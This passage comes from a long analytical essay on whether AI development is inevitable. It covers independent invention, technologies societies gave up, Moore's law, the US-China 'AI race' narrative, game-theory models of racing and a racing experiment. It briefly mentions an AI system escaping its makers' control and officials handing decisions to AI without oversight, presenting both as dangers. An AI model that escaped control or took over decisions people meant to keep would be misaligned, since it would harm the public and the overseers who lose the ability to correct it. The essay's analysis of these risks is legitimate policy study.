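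The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so its authors stand to gain if readers believe it. Luke Drago's long reply, *Technocalvinism*, compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth who would be saved. Drago has a business interest too, as a founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual people. Both sides have reasons to choose convenient examples, and some examples on each side are weaker than they look.

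### How often do people invent the same thing twice?

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a description of almost the same device. Ten years later Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science. As John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, when only one person made a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it, which is why scientists worry so much about being first.

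Famous cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention cannot show how common this is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure it, and Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) adds a count of major inventions. The results differ enormously.

| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
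|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | At most 5.6% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | About 0.02% |
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

The last figure counts only inventions that at least two people got to work, or nearly did. It rises to 55% if it includes serious failed attempts and workable descriptions, such as the transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 and probably never built.

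Differences in importance explain much of the gap. Potter started from a list of inventions that changed history, while most patents and papers change very little. Biologists can often guess in advance which proteins are important, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

Clancy used these rates to calculate how likely a discovery is to remain unmade if the original discoverer gives up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of making it each year, the chance that nobody does in the next twenty years is between 54% and 67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, as it might be for a discovery that everyone knows is important, that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that the most central discoveries are fairly secure, but that the lesser ones that build on them could easily have been different.

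Even Potter's 38% is compatible with many missed inventions. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one and 264 have two or more. So 42% of the touched apples have more than one hand on them, even though over a third of all the apples are untouched. But if a thousand new hands reached in every year, fewer than 1% of the apples would still be untouched after five years. A high rate of simultaneous invention is therefore consistent with many inventions being delayed but few being missed forever.

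Some technologies came very late. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but according to the magazine Asterisk, the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. Europeans already had mechanical clocks by then.

Simultaneous inventors also tend to have a lot in common. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran their first jet engines in the spring of 1937, in Britain and Germany respectively, when both countries were building up their air forces. If either man had given up, the world would still have had jets. But we can't tell from the number of inventors whether jets would have arrived as soon if the two governments had not been preparing for an air war.

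Scientists separated by politics provide a better test. After the First World War began, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year of the war. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody in America could help with when he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy adds that the arrival of Soviet mathematics had no obvious large effect on the field's overall quality, perhaps because each side had found the most important ideas for itself.

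Clancy's later essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?* concludes that policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies substantially, but that the major ones tend to arrive eventually. This is very different from Mechanize's "already written" claim, because the order and details may be what people care about most.

### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

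They also list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented, but it is a poor example. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys, but the Spanish found no carts, wagons or potter's wheels there, even though the Maya had built a nearly straight causeway more than 60 miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart. The llamas are weak support for his argument because they lived in the Andes and the wheeled toys come from Mesoamerica, so no known society had both.

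The lack of wheelbarrows is the better objection, though the Aztec capital stood in a lake and canoes carried much of its freight. A determinist can say that the wheel was less useful there. This may well be right, but it changes the claim from one that societies at the same stage all get the same technologies to one that each gets only those useful enough in its own circumstances.

Societies seem to converge more on needs than on artefacts. People invented writing independently three or four times, by Asterisk's count, but the Incas administered a large empire with knotted cords instead of written documents. A state that collects taxes has to record who has paid, but can do so in more than one way.

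Determinists sometimes dismiss cases that don't fit their view by saying that the society was not a real technological civilisation. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, examines five ways to make this distinction and rejects them all.

If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, the claim that all civilisations converge on these things is true by definition. Defining civilisation by enduring art favours people who built in stone. The Kushan, for example, built wooden towers at least 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar in the second century, but fire destroyed them completely. Defining it by how well a society treats its people would exclude inventive tyrannies, and defining it by survival would exclude the losers of every war.

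The remaining test is how much a society contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Maas thinks many people use this test without saying so. But historians disagree about whether coal, printing, a large population or a culture of improvement mattered most, so they can't agree on which earlier inventions led to it. Maas would count every society as evidence and then argue about how much weight each deserves.

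That rule prevents circular arguments, but it doesn't settle how much weight each society should get as evidence. Maas accepts that recent societies teach more about the present. He also quotes Heilbroner's view that technical change followed a more predictable path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome, because markets push firms in the same direction. If Heilbroner was right, historians can learn a good deal from the Maya about what people can do without, but little about whether a company with competitors could do the same.

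### Everything possible, eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a stronger version of the inevitability claim, called the technology completion conjecture. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes it as the claim that, unless people effectively stop doing research, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

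The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines, and has no deadline. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it in 1991. The tools of Babbage's time were probably good enough to build it. This still counts as a success for the conjecture, although the machine came about 170 years after the design. Sandberg notes that most work on path dependence covers short periods, while the conjecture covers all of history.

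An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these two timescales are. Suppose that five governments could each develop some dangerous technology, and that each has a 0.1% chance a year of deciding to do it. The chance that all five hold back for *T* years is

0.999^(5T).

The chance that a ban lasts is 86% for 30 years, 22% for 300 years and practically zero for 3,000. Somebody who expects the technology to arrive eventually can therefore still expect a ban to last a working lifetime. The real chances would not stay constant or be independent, since one government's decision would alarm the other four.

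The conjecture also leaves the order of inventions open. Sandberg suggests that people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented the epidemics that killed so many in the Americas. He argues that governments and researchers should speed up protective technologies. He doubts that bans can hold forever, because none of those he reviewed was completely effective.

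Step 4 of the rivalry argument is that nobody can change the rules of competition in time. A conjecture about the whole of history does little to support this step, because laws and treaties need to hold only long enough for people to find something better.

### What have people refused?

Maas has also collected cases in which people delayed or gave up a technology that looked useful. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and an early Soviet version of the internet. Maas has said that his full working list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper analysis. At least one case in the essay, a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, does not belong on the list, because villagers kept their guns.

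The research group AI Impacts looks for a narrower kind of case, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three. One is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments.

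Those figures describe the gain to the whole world. A country that declined to cool the planet would not fall behind its neighbours, because they would go without the cooling too. AI Impacts admits that this is the biggest reason to doubt its cases, since it is often unclear who could have captured the value. A holdout loses to rivals only when somebody else gets ahead, so geoengineering offers little evidence about step 2. The next four cases fit the rivalry argument better.

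**Nuclear weapons** gave their owners a military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. According to Verfassungsblog, governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden ended its programme in the late 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many of the countries that held back were protected by a nuclear-armed ally, which partly substituted for having their own weapons. Sweden had no formal alliance, although its leaders privately expected American help in a war.

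This restraint has lasted more than half a century in Sweden's case, but it never included the United States or the Soviet Union. Sandberg thinks it has depended on political pressure more than on law, along with the expense of making the material for a bomb. Nor was it always free of cost. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. (Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not simply have used the warheads.)

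President Nixon ended the American programme to develop **biological weapons** in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States suffered no visible harm from stopping when the Soviet Union did not. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders had never much liked a weapon that acted slowly and could infect their own side. The treaty still has no inspectors. Sandberg credits a strong taboo with limiting the spread of these weapons, but thinks the risk may be growing.

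Human cloning has been a realistic prospect since 1996, when Dolly the sheep was born. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human biology is probably not an absolute barrier. Most countries banned human cloning, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Sandberg attributes this to low demand. Barnett and colleagues add that even a country that wanted to breed talented clones would wait decades for any benefit. Infertile couples, the most likely customers, have other treatments. Governments can therefore learn very little from this case about refusing a technology that brings benefits within a year.

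**Nuclear power** pays off sooner, though still slowly. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany closed its last in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions can cost a country from a billion to tens of billions of dollars a year. Ten billion dollars is 0.5% of a $2 trillion economy, which is about the size of Italy's. That may be a large waste, but it would not let a rival conquer or bankrupt Italy. Italy could burn gas and buy electricity from its neighbours, including France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors.

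Nuclear power also shows how restraint can reinforce itself, creating a lock-in that favours those who refuse a technology. At first, each doubling of capacity made reactors cheaper to build. AI Impacts argues that after about 1970, regulation and protest raised costs both directly and by leaving engineers fewer plants to learn from. The higher costs then reduced the number of buyers.

### Poor technologies and convenient definitions

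A sceptic will say that most of Maas's cases are bad ideas. A nuclear-powered aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect its crew. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it is hard to think of a target that would need it. Maas writes that American electric cars lost popularity in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine. But electric cars also had a much shorter range, because the batteries of the day held far less energy than a tank of petrol. If the sceptic is right, people lost nothing by refusing these technologies, and the cases don't show whether people can refuse technologies that are harder to give up.

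Maas anticipated this reply. He argues that people tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, even when decision makers had other reasons to drop it, such as a treaty or a quarrel between ministries. Abandoned projects also leave fewer records than finished ones, so the list is probably too short. Both points are fair, but the list can't show how common refusal is without a count of all the attractive technologies, since 160 refusals would be more than half of 300 but only about 0.5% of 30,000.

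Drago argues that Barnett and colleagues have the same problem in reverse. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. But when they discuss nuclear energy and cloning, they claim only that people can't refuse a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Drago calls this unfalsifiable because they judge whether an advantage was decisive by whether people adopted the technology.

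That objection is a little unfair about cloning, since anyone could have said in 1996 that clones would take decades to grow up, but it is a good objection to their treatment of energy. Solar power was long a poor substitute for coal, and it became a good one because governments and investors paid for it while it was still too expensive. So whether a substitute exists may depend on whether somebody decided to develop one.

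The cost of creating one can be modest. Suppose a technology gets 20% cheaper each time its total production doubles. If it starts at twice its rival's price, it needs about 3.1 doublings to catch up, which means reaching between eight and nine times its initial total production. This assumes the rival's price stays fixed, but supervised AI's rival would also get cheaper with use.

Barnett and colleagues could make their claim testable by fixing its terms beforehand. One version would be the following.

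- Forecasters estimate, before anyone deploys a technology, that it would raise an adopter's output or military strength by at least 20% within five years, compared with the best substitute.
- At least three rivals can afford it.
- If both conditions hold, one of the rivals will deploy it within ten years. Within another ten, each of the others will have followed or lost a fifth of its market or territory.

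Choosing the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. Researchers would then select technologies from old forecasts, so that forgotten ones were as likely to be selected as famous ones. If 30 technologies qualified and rivals adopted all of them, the result would support the claim, though it could still occur by chance with a true refusal rate of up to about 10%.

Three of the four cases above would probably not qualify. Cloning is too slow, nuclear power has substitutes, and biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons do seem to qualify, but only half of the prediction held for them. Several rivals built them within twenty years of 1945. Most of the other countries that could have afforded nuclear weapons did not build them, and those countries still have their territory.

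### Invention, use and unsupervised use

Arguments about inevitability often treat three different predictions as one: that somebody will invent a capability, that people will use it, and that they will use it without oversight. Simultaneous invention and the completion conjecture are relevant only to the first, and the failed bans on machinery and encryption are relevant to the second. Barnett and colleagues offer almost nothing on the third, which the rivalry argument depends on.

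Their cleaning robots illustrate the gap. A firm with a thousand robots and no cleaners has automated the labour, but it can still employ people to inspect rooms, handle complaints and switch off a robot that misbehaves. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year to run, and a supervisor who earns $60,000 looks after 50 of them. Supervision then adds $1,200 per robot, or 6%. A rival without supervisors would have slightly lower costs until one of its robots caused expensive damage, such as flooding a hotel. Giving each supervisor more robots reduces the cost per robot further, but at some point the supervisor can no longer tell what the robots are doing well enough to oversee them.

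Drago concedes that AI tools for human workers may not always be as cheap as full automation for every task, but he wants developers to build them anyway. He thinks such tools could improve faster because they have more individual customers. He also relies on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, a part of his argument that quickly became outdated. He says the opportunity may not last, since people who have lost their jobs can't buy tools.

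One of his proposals is a personal AI, trained on its owner's values and data, that negotiates and trades for that person. It would keep income in the hands of ordinary people. But it might also make thousands of decisions a day that the owner never reviews, which would delegate as much control as anything Mechanize proposes. Losing most human jobs and letting machines make the decisions are separate outcomes, and a society could have either without the other.

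The three predictions also call for different kinds of law. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. They fail against cheap technologies that many people want and can develop in private. AI has some features of each, since training the largest models takes a huge data centre but copying a finished one takes very little equipment. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is hard to disguise. Verfassungsblog is similarly cautious, noting that AI has profitable uses at every stage of its development and that no single institution owns it.

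A government that only wants to prevent unsupervised use has an easier task. Sandberg observes that bans restrain businesses more effectively than the technology itself, because businesses fear lawsuits. In 2006 the United States held back online gambling by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments, so it did not have to find every gambler. A regulator could require banks to keep a person who can overturn an AI system's decision on a loan. It would not have to stop anybody from inventing the system, and it can already identify the banks. Imposing such a rule on another country's army would be much harder.

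## Does believing in a race help to create one?

A minister who thinks nobody can stop a technology has little reason to regulate it. If most ministers think so, the technology spreads without rules, and its spread seems to prove them right. Belief in determinism can therefore influence events even if determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

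Competitive determinism could work the same way. A government that believes it is in a race for AI may drop safety rules and spend heavily to win, which gives other governments a reason to do likewise.

### Determinism as an excuse

The sociologist Sally Wyatt distinguished four kinds of determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). People use justificatory determinism to defend decisions, as when an employer tells staff that new technology makes redundancies unavoidable. Descriptive determinism is a scholar's account of technology developing by itself and changing society. Methodological determinism is the research habit of starting the study of a society with its machines. Normative determinism describes a society that no longer holds technology politically accountable.

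A careful history of the bicycle can refute descriptive determinism, but it does much less against justificatory determinism, which an employer can use as an excuse as long as the staff believe it. In passages reproduced in STS Infrastructures (2019), Wyatt objects that determinism absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make and use, and warns other scholars that subtler histories will not make determinism disappear.

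Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes how the excuse that technology follows its own course can become true. Citizens who believe it expect their government only to help them adapt. The government then leaves the decisions to companies and engineers, so technology does develop without political control. Dotson's example is the word "agribusiness", which powerful people in the mid-twentieth-century United States used to present industrial farming as the inevitable next stage. Farm policy moved towards corporate subsidies, and anyone who now wants smaller, less chemical-intensive farms has to work against that policy. Dotson calls the rhetoric one factor in the change but doesn't estimate how much it contributed. Cheaper food and corporate lobbying could explain much of the change without it.

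### A forecast that companies planned by

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. For instance, a sound bank can fail because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

Moore's law is the usual example from technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of transistors a company could economically put on a chip had doubled in each of the previous four years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, he projected 65,000 per chip by 1975. That year Moore, by then running Intel, lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

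Mollick (2006) found that such revisions explain part of the law's reputation for accuracy. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number of transistors by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. The popular version, doubling every 18 months, gives about 100, and the 26 months Mollick measured for memory chips gives about 25. Moore also left the years 1965 to 1968 blank on his graph, because no chip of that period came close to what manufacturers could have made. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without that explanation, which made the growth look steadier than it had been.

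The forecast could still have influenced the industry. A new generation of chips requires new equipment and materials from many companies, and a supplier gains little by being ready years before the others. If they all expect the next generation in the same year, each has a reason to be ready by then. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law to coordinate suppliers in this way, since Intel depended on them to keep up. They set up national and then international roadmaps that set out what the industry should achieve and when. Moore also used the law to sell chips and outcompete other firms.

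Belief is a weaker explanation of the early years. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." Mollick gives more weight to Japanese competition. Previously, when most American manufacturers were late with a memory chip, the whole generation arrived late and nobody lost much. In the early 1980s American firms delayed their 64K memory chips by trying out techniques meant for the next generation. Japanese firms improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Their costs fell as their output grew, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japan had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

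This is good evidence for step 2 of the rivalry argument, that rivals punish holdouts, at least in a market where customers care mostly about price. But the Japanese government had funded 40% of the research programme that prepared those firms, so public policy helped set the pace that competition then forced firms to match.

Although constructivists favour Paul Ceruzzi's history of the personal computer, his *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005) drew a determinist conclusion from the same law. It argued that chips had improved at a steady rate through forty years of political and economic upheaval, which is hard to explain if society shapes technology. The roadmaps partly explain this, because companies that plan years ahead by a common schedule will keep to it through a recession, but a schedule can't make a technology possible. In the 1960s airlines and governments widely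 expected supersonic travel to become normal, yet only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde. Shared expectations helped chips because transistors happened to get cheaper and better as they shrank. Misa (2019) also seeks a middle ground, attributing the law's best decades, from 1975 to 2005, to an era whose economic structures favoured some technologies over others.

### How the story of an AI race spread

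In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to that plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best humans at all cognitive work. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. An official later decided this was a sales pitch.

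Other people then used the story for purposes of their own.

| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, before the Senate | Fewer restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
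| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | A trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | A five-point plan to win the "AI war" |

Several of them stood to gain from this story. Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The story has also been used to support opposite policies. Officials under President Biden used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while President Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

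The story could still be true, just as an arms manufacturer can be right about an enemy. Transformer accepts that some of the story's promoters have sincere and legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research institutes that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect more recent examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. A technology lobbyist argued that separate AI laws in each state would slow the United States down in its race with China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. These are examples of justificatory determinism in Wyatt's sense, except that they appeal to a rival rather than to technology. Hegseth may also believe his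 argument, as well as using it to justify his orders.

Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race helps to produce one. They describe a security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, another sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. The mechanism is familiar from other arms races, but the evidence that American rhetoric has already changed Chinese policy is thin. Transformer reports a single remark by a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference, who was in a position to know. The participant complained that the American AI Action Plan of 2025, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

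### What China appears to want

China's published plans don't describe a race to AGI. According to Transformer, the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through existing industries, partly to cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for a single project.

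Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the party's attitude "very instrumental" because it asks what a technology can do for its goals in five years' time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing, but for efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

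Others expect this to change. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend far less on it than American ones do, but this doesn't clearly show what they are aiming for. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that a bet on enormous computing power would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips. China might adopt a strategy closer to the American one if it had more chips.

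A country can also compete hard without pursuing AGI. China could still put pressure on its rivals by using ordinary AI in every factory, port and ministry. So the specialists' evidence counts against the idea that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, but much less against the idea that they are rivals in AI.

### Can people race when it does not pay?

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes how people behave from what would benefit them. Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters, because winning at chess gets them nothing. AI companies and governments may likewise be rushing even though going fast does not benefit them.

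The distinction matters because people use the race to excuse imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals who supposedly can't risk slowing down. Both excuses hold only if the rewards go to the fastest. Grace compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Some horses may hold treasure and others soldiers, and a city can't tell which from its enemies' hurry.

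Grace leaves open what is in the horses, so the comparison shows what advocates of racing have to prove but doesn't refute them. It also makes restraint look safer than it may be. Greek soldiers in a wooden horse would sack only the city that let them in, whereas an AI system that escaped its makers' control in one country could harm even countries that had held back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assess whether racing is worthwhile. They first present the best case for it, which makes four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else; that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage; and that some rival is already racing or probably will. Advocates add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so a slower pace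 would not help them much, and that AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a huge one.

If this case's assumptions are true, a government that waits for proof of its rival's intentions may get it too late. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a score, then revise two of the scores to reflect their objections.

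| Outcome for a country | Score in the case for racing | Score after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a mutual race because haste adds to several dangers, such as loss of control, misuse and a war to stop the other side from winning. Reducing some of these dangers requires laws and agreements, which take time however good the technology is. Testing also achieves little if it reveals a dangerous system but the developer feels unable to stop. And if racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems.

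They lower the score for racing alone because a lead may not last. On a five-level scale of computer security, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would keep out the most capable states. A rival could therefore steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Arbel and Tokson add that rivals learn from a leader's success. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage depends on factories and practical skill.

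On the revised scores alone, a country still has no reason to hold back. If the rival races with probability *p*, the expected score is 3 − 2*p* for racing and 3 − 3*p* for holding back, so racing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the scores matters, but the order alone is enough to produce this result.

Their argument therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Let *p*ᵣ be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and *p*ₕ the chance if it holds back. Holding back is better when

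3*p*ₕ < 2*p*ᵣ.

If the rival is 90% likely to race when the country does, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers that chance below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would make a substantial difference, especially when combined with agreements that each side can verify or threats to disable a rival's project. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They also mention that a disaster such as human extinction could be worse than a rival's victory. If so, a mutual race should score below zero in the table, and restraint would be right even against a rival that was certain to race.

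### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when the rules of a game put them in a real race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

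A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was about equally common at maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

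The rules help to explain why. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. Even in the riskiest group, the chance of losing those points is 10%, which leaves an expected total of about 99. At every level of risk, then, a player facing a rival who always chose Safe could expect a much higher score by choosing Unsafe once.

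The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player who was a step behind. This second result is fragile, because it narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance in one version of the analysis and failed it in another. The estimate also pointed the other way when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe. In that case, the player was somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again if ahead.

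The experiment is decent evidence that risky behaviour spreads between rivals. It can't show how much of the behaviour comes from competition, because there was no comparison group without rivals. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race. Players could also see exactly what their rivals had done, but governments often have to guess, as they do in the war games and forecasts of vicarious selection.

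### When would a different belief change anything?

Beliefs about a rival matter most when a country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Suppose the revised scores are 3 for mutual restraint, 2.5 for racing alone, because the winner might lose control of its own system, 1 for a race between both countries, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival races is above one in three. A government that lowered its estimate of that chance from 60% to 20% after reading China's plans should stop racing, but one that lowered it from 90% to 50% should continue, even though its earlier estimate was badly wrong.

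One side's disbelief is not enough to prevent a race, because the rival makes the same calculation. If Washington concluded that there was no race while Beijing still put the chance of an American sprint at 50%, Beijing would have reason to race, and Washington would soon have reason to believe in the race again. Each government needs evidence about the other and needs to know that the other has such evidence too. Inspections can provide this, unlike newspaper articles. The summit talks on AI in 2026 at least gave the two governments a chance to ask each other.

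In a true prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, better information about the rival does not change the outcome, because each side does better by racing even if it knows the other is holding back. Only a change in the rewards would help, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement.

More accurate beliefs about AI could even speed up a race. Rendall and colleagues note that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this disbelief leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control but may also make a preventive war less likely. A government that came to believe in AI's power before it believed in the danger would probably race harder.

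People may also continue a race after their original reason for it has gone. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and noted German interest in uranium. Technology and Society presents the letter as the model of a warning that starts a race. The letter alone led to little more than a committee, and the huge American effort followed British calculations in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Germany never made a sustained attempt to build one. The fear was still reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and nobody outside Germany could be sure how far they had got. By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown the Allies that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb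 against Japan.

By then the project had a budget, a large staff and another enemy. Similar things sustain the AI race. An American company that stopped worrying about China would still compete with other American companies for customers and investors, and a lobbyist who uses China to oppose a safety bill could find another argument. Better evidence is more likely to change legislators' minds than those of paid lobbyists.

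Belief in a race matters most to step 4 of the rivalry argument, the claim that nobody can change the rules of competition in time. Legislators who accept that claim won't try to change the rules, and their inaction will look like evidence for it. The belief matters less to step 3, the claim that no supervised arrangement competes as well. Arbel and Tokson expect a race to push officials into delegating too much to AI, because machines decide faster than people can. But a government can hurry to build powerful AI and still insist that people approve what the AI does. Whether that approval takes too long depends on the work, not on what anyone believes about China.

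## Has rivalry led firms and armed forces to hand control to AI?

In 2026 AI companies and governments made several decisions about human oversight that can be compared with the rivalry argument's predictions. Delegating control is weak evidence for the argument by itself, because managers also delegate to save effort, weaken their employees or look modern. If rivals are forcing organisations to delegate, the following should be true.

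1. Organisations delegate soon after a rival has done so, or has threatened them in some other way.
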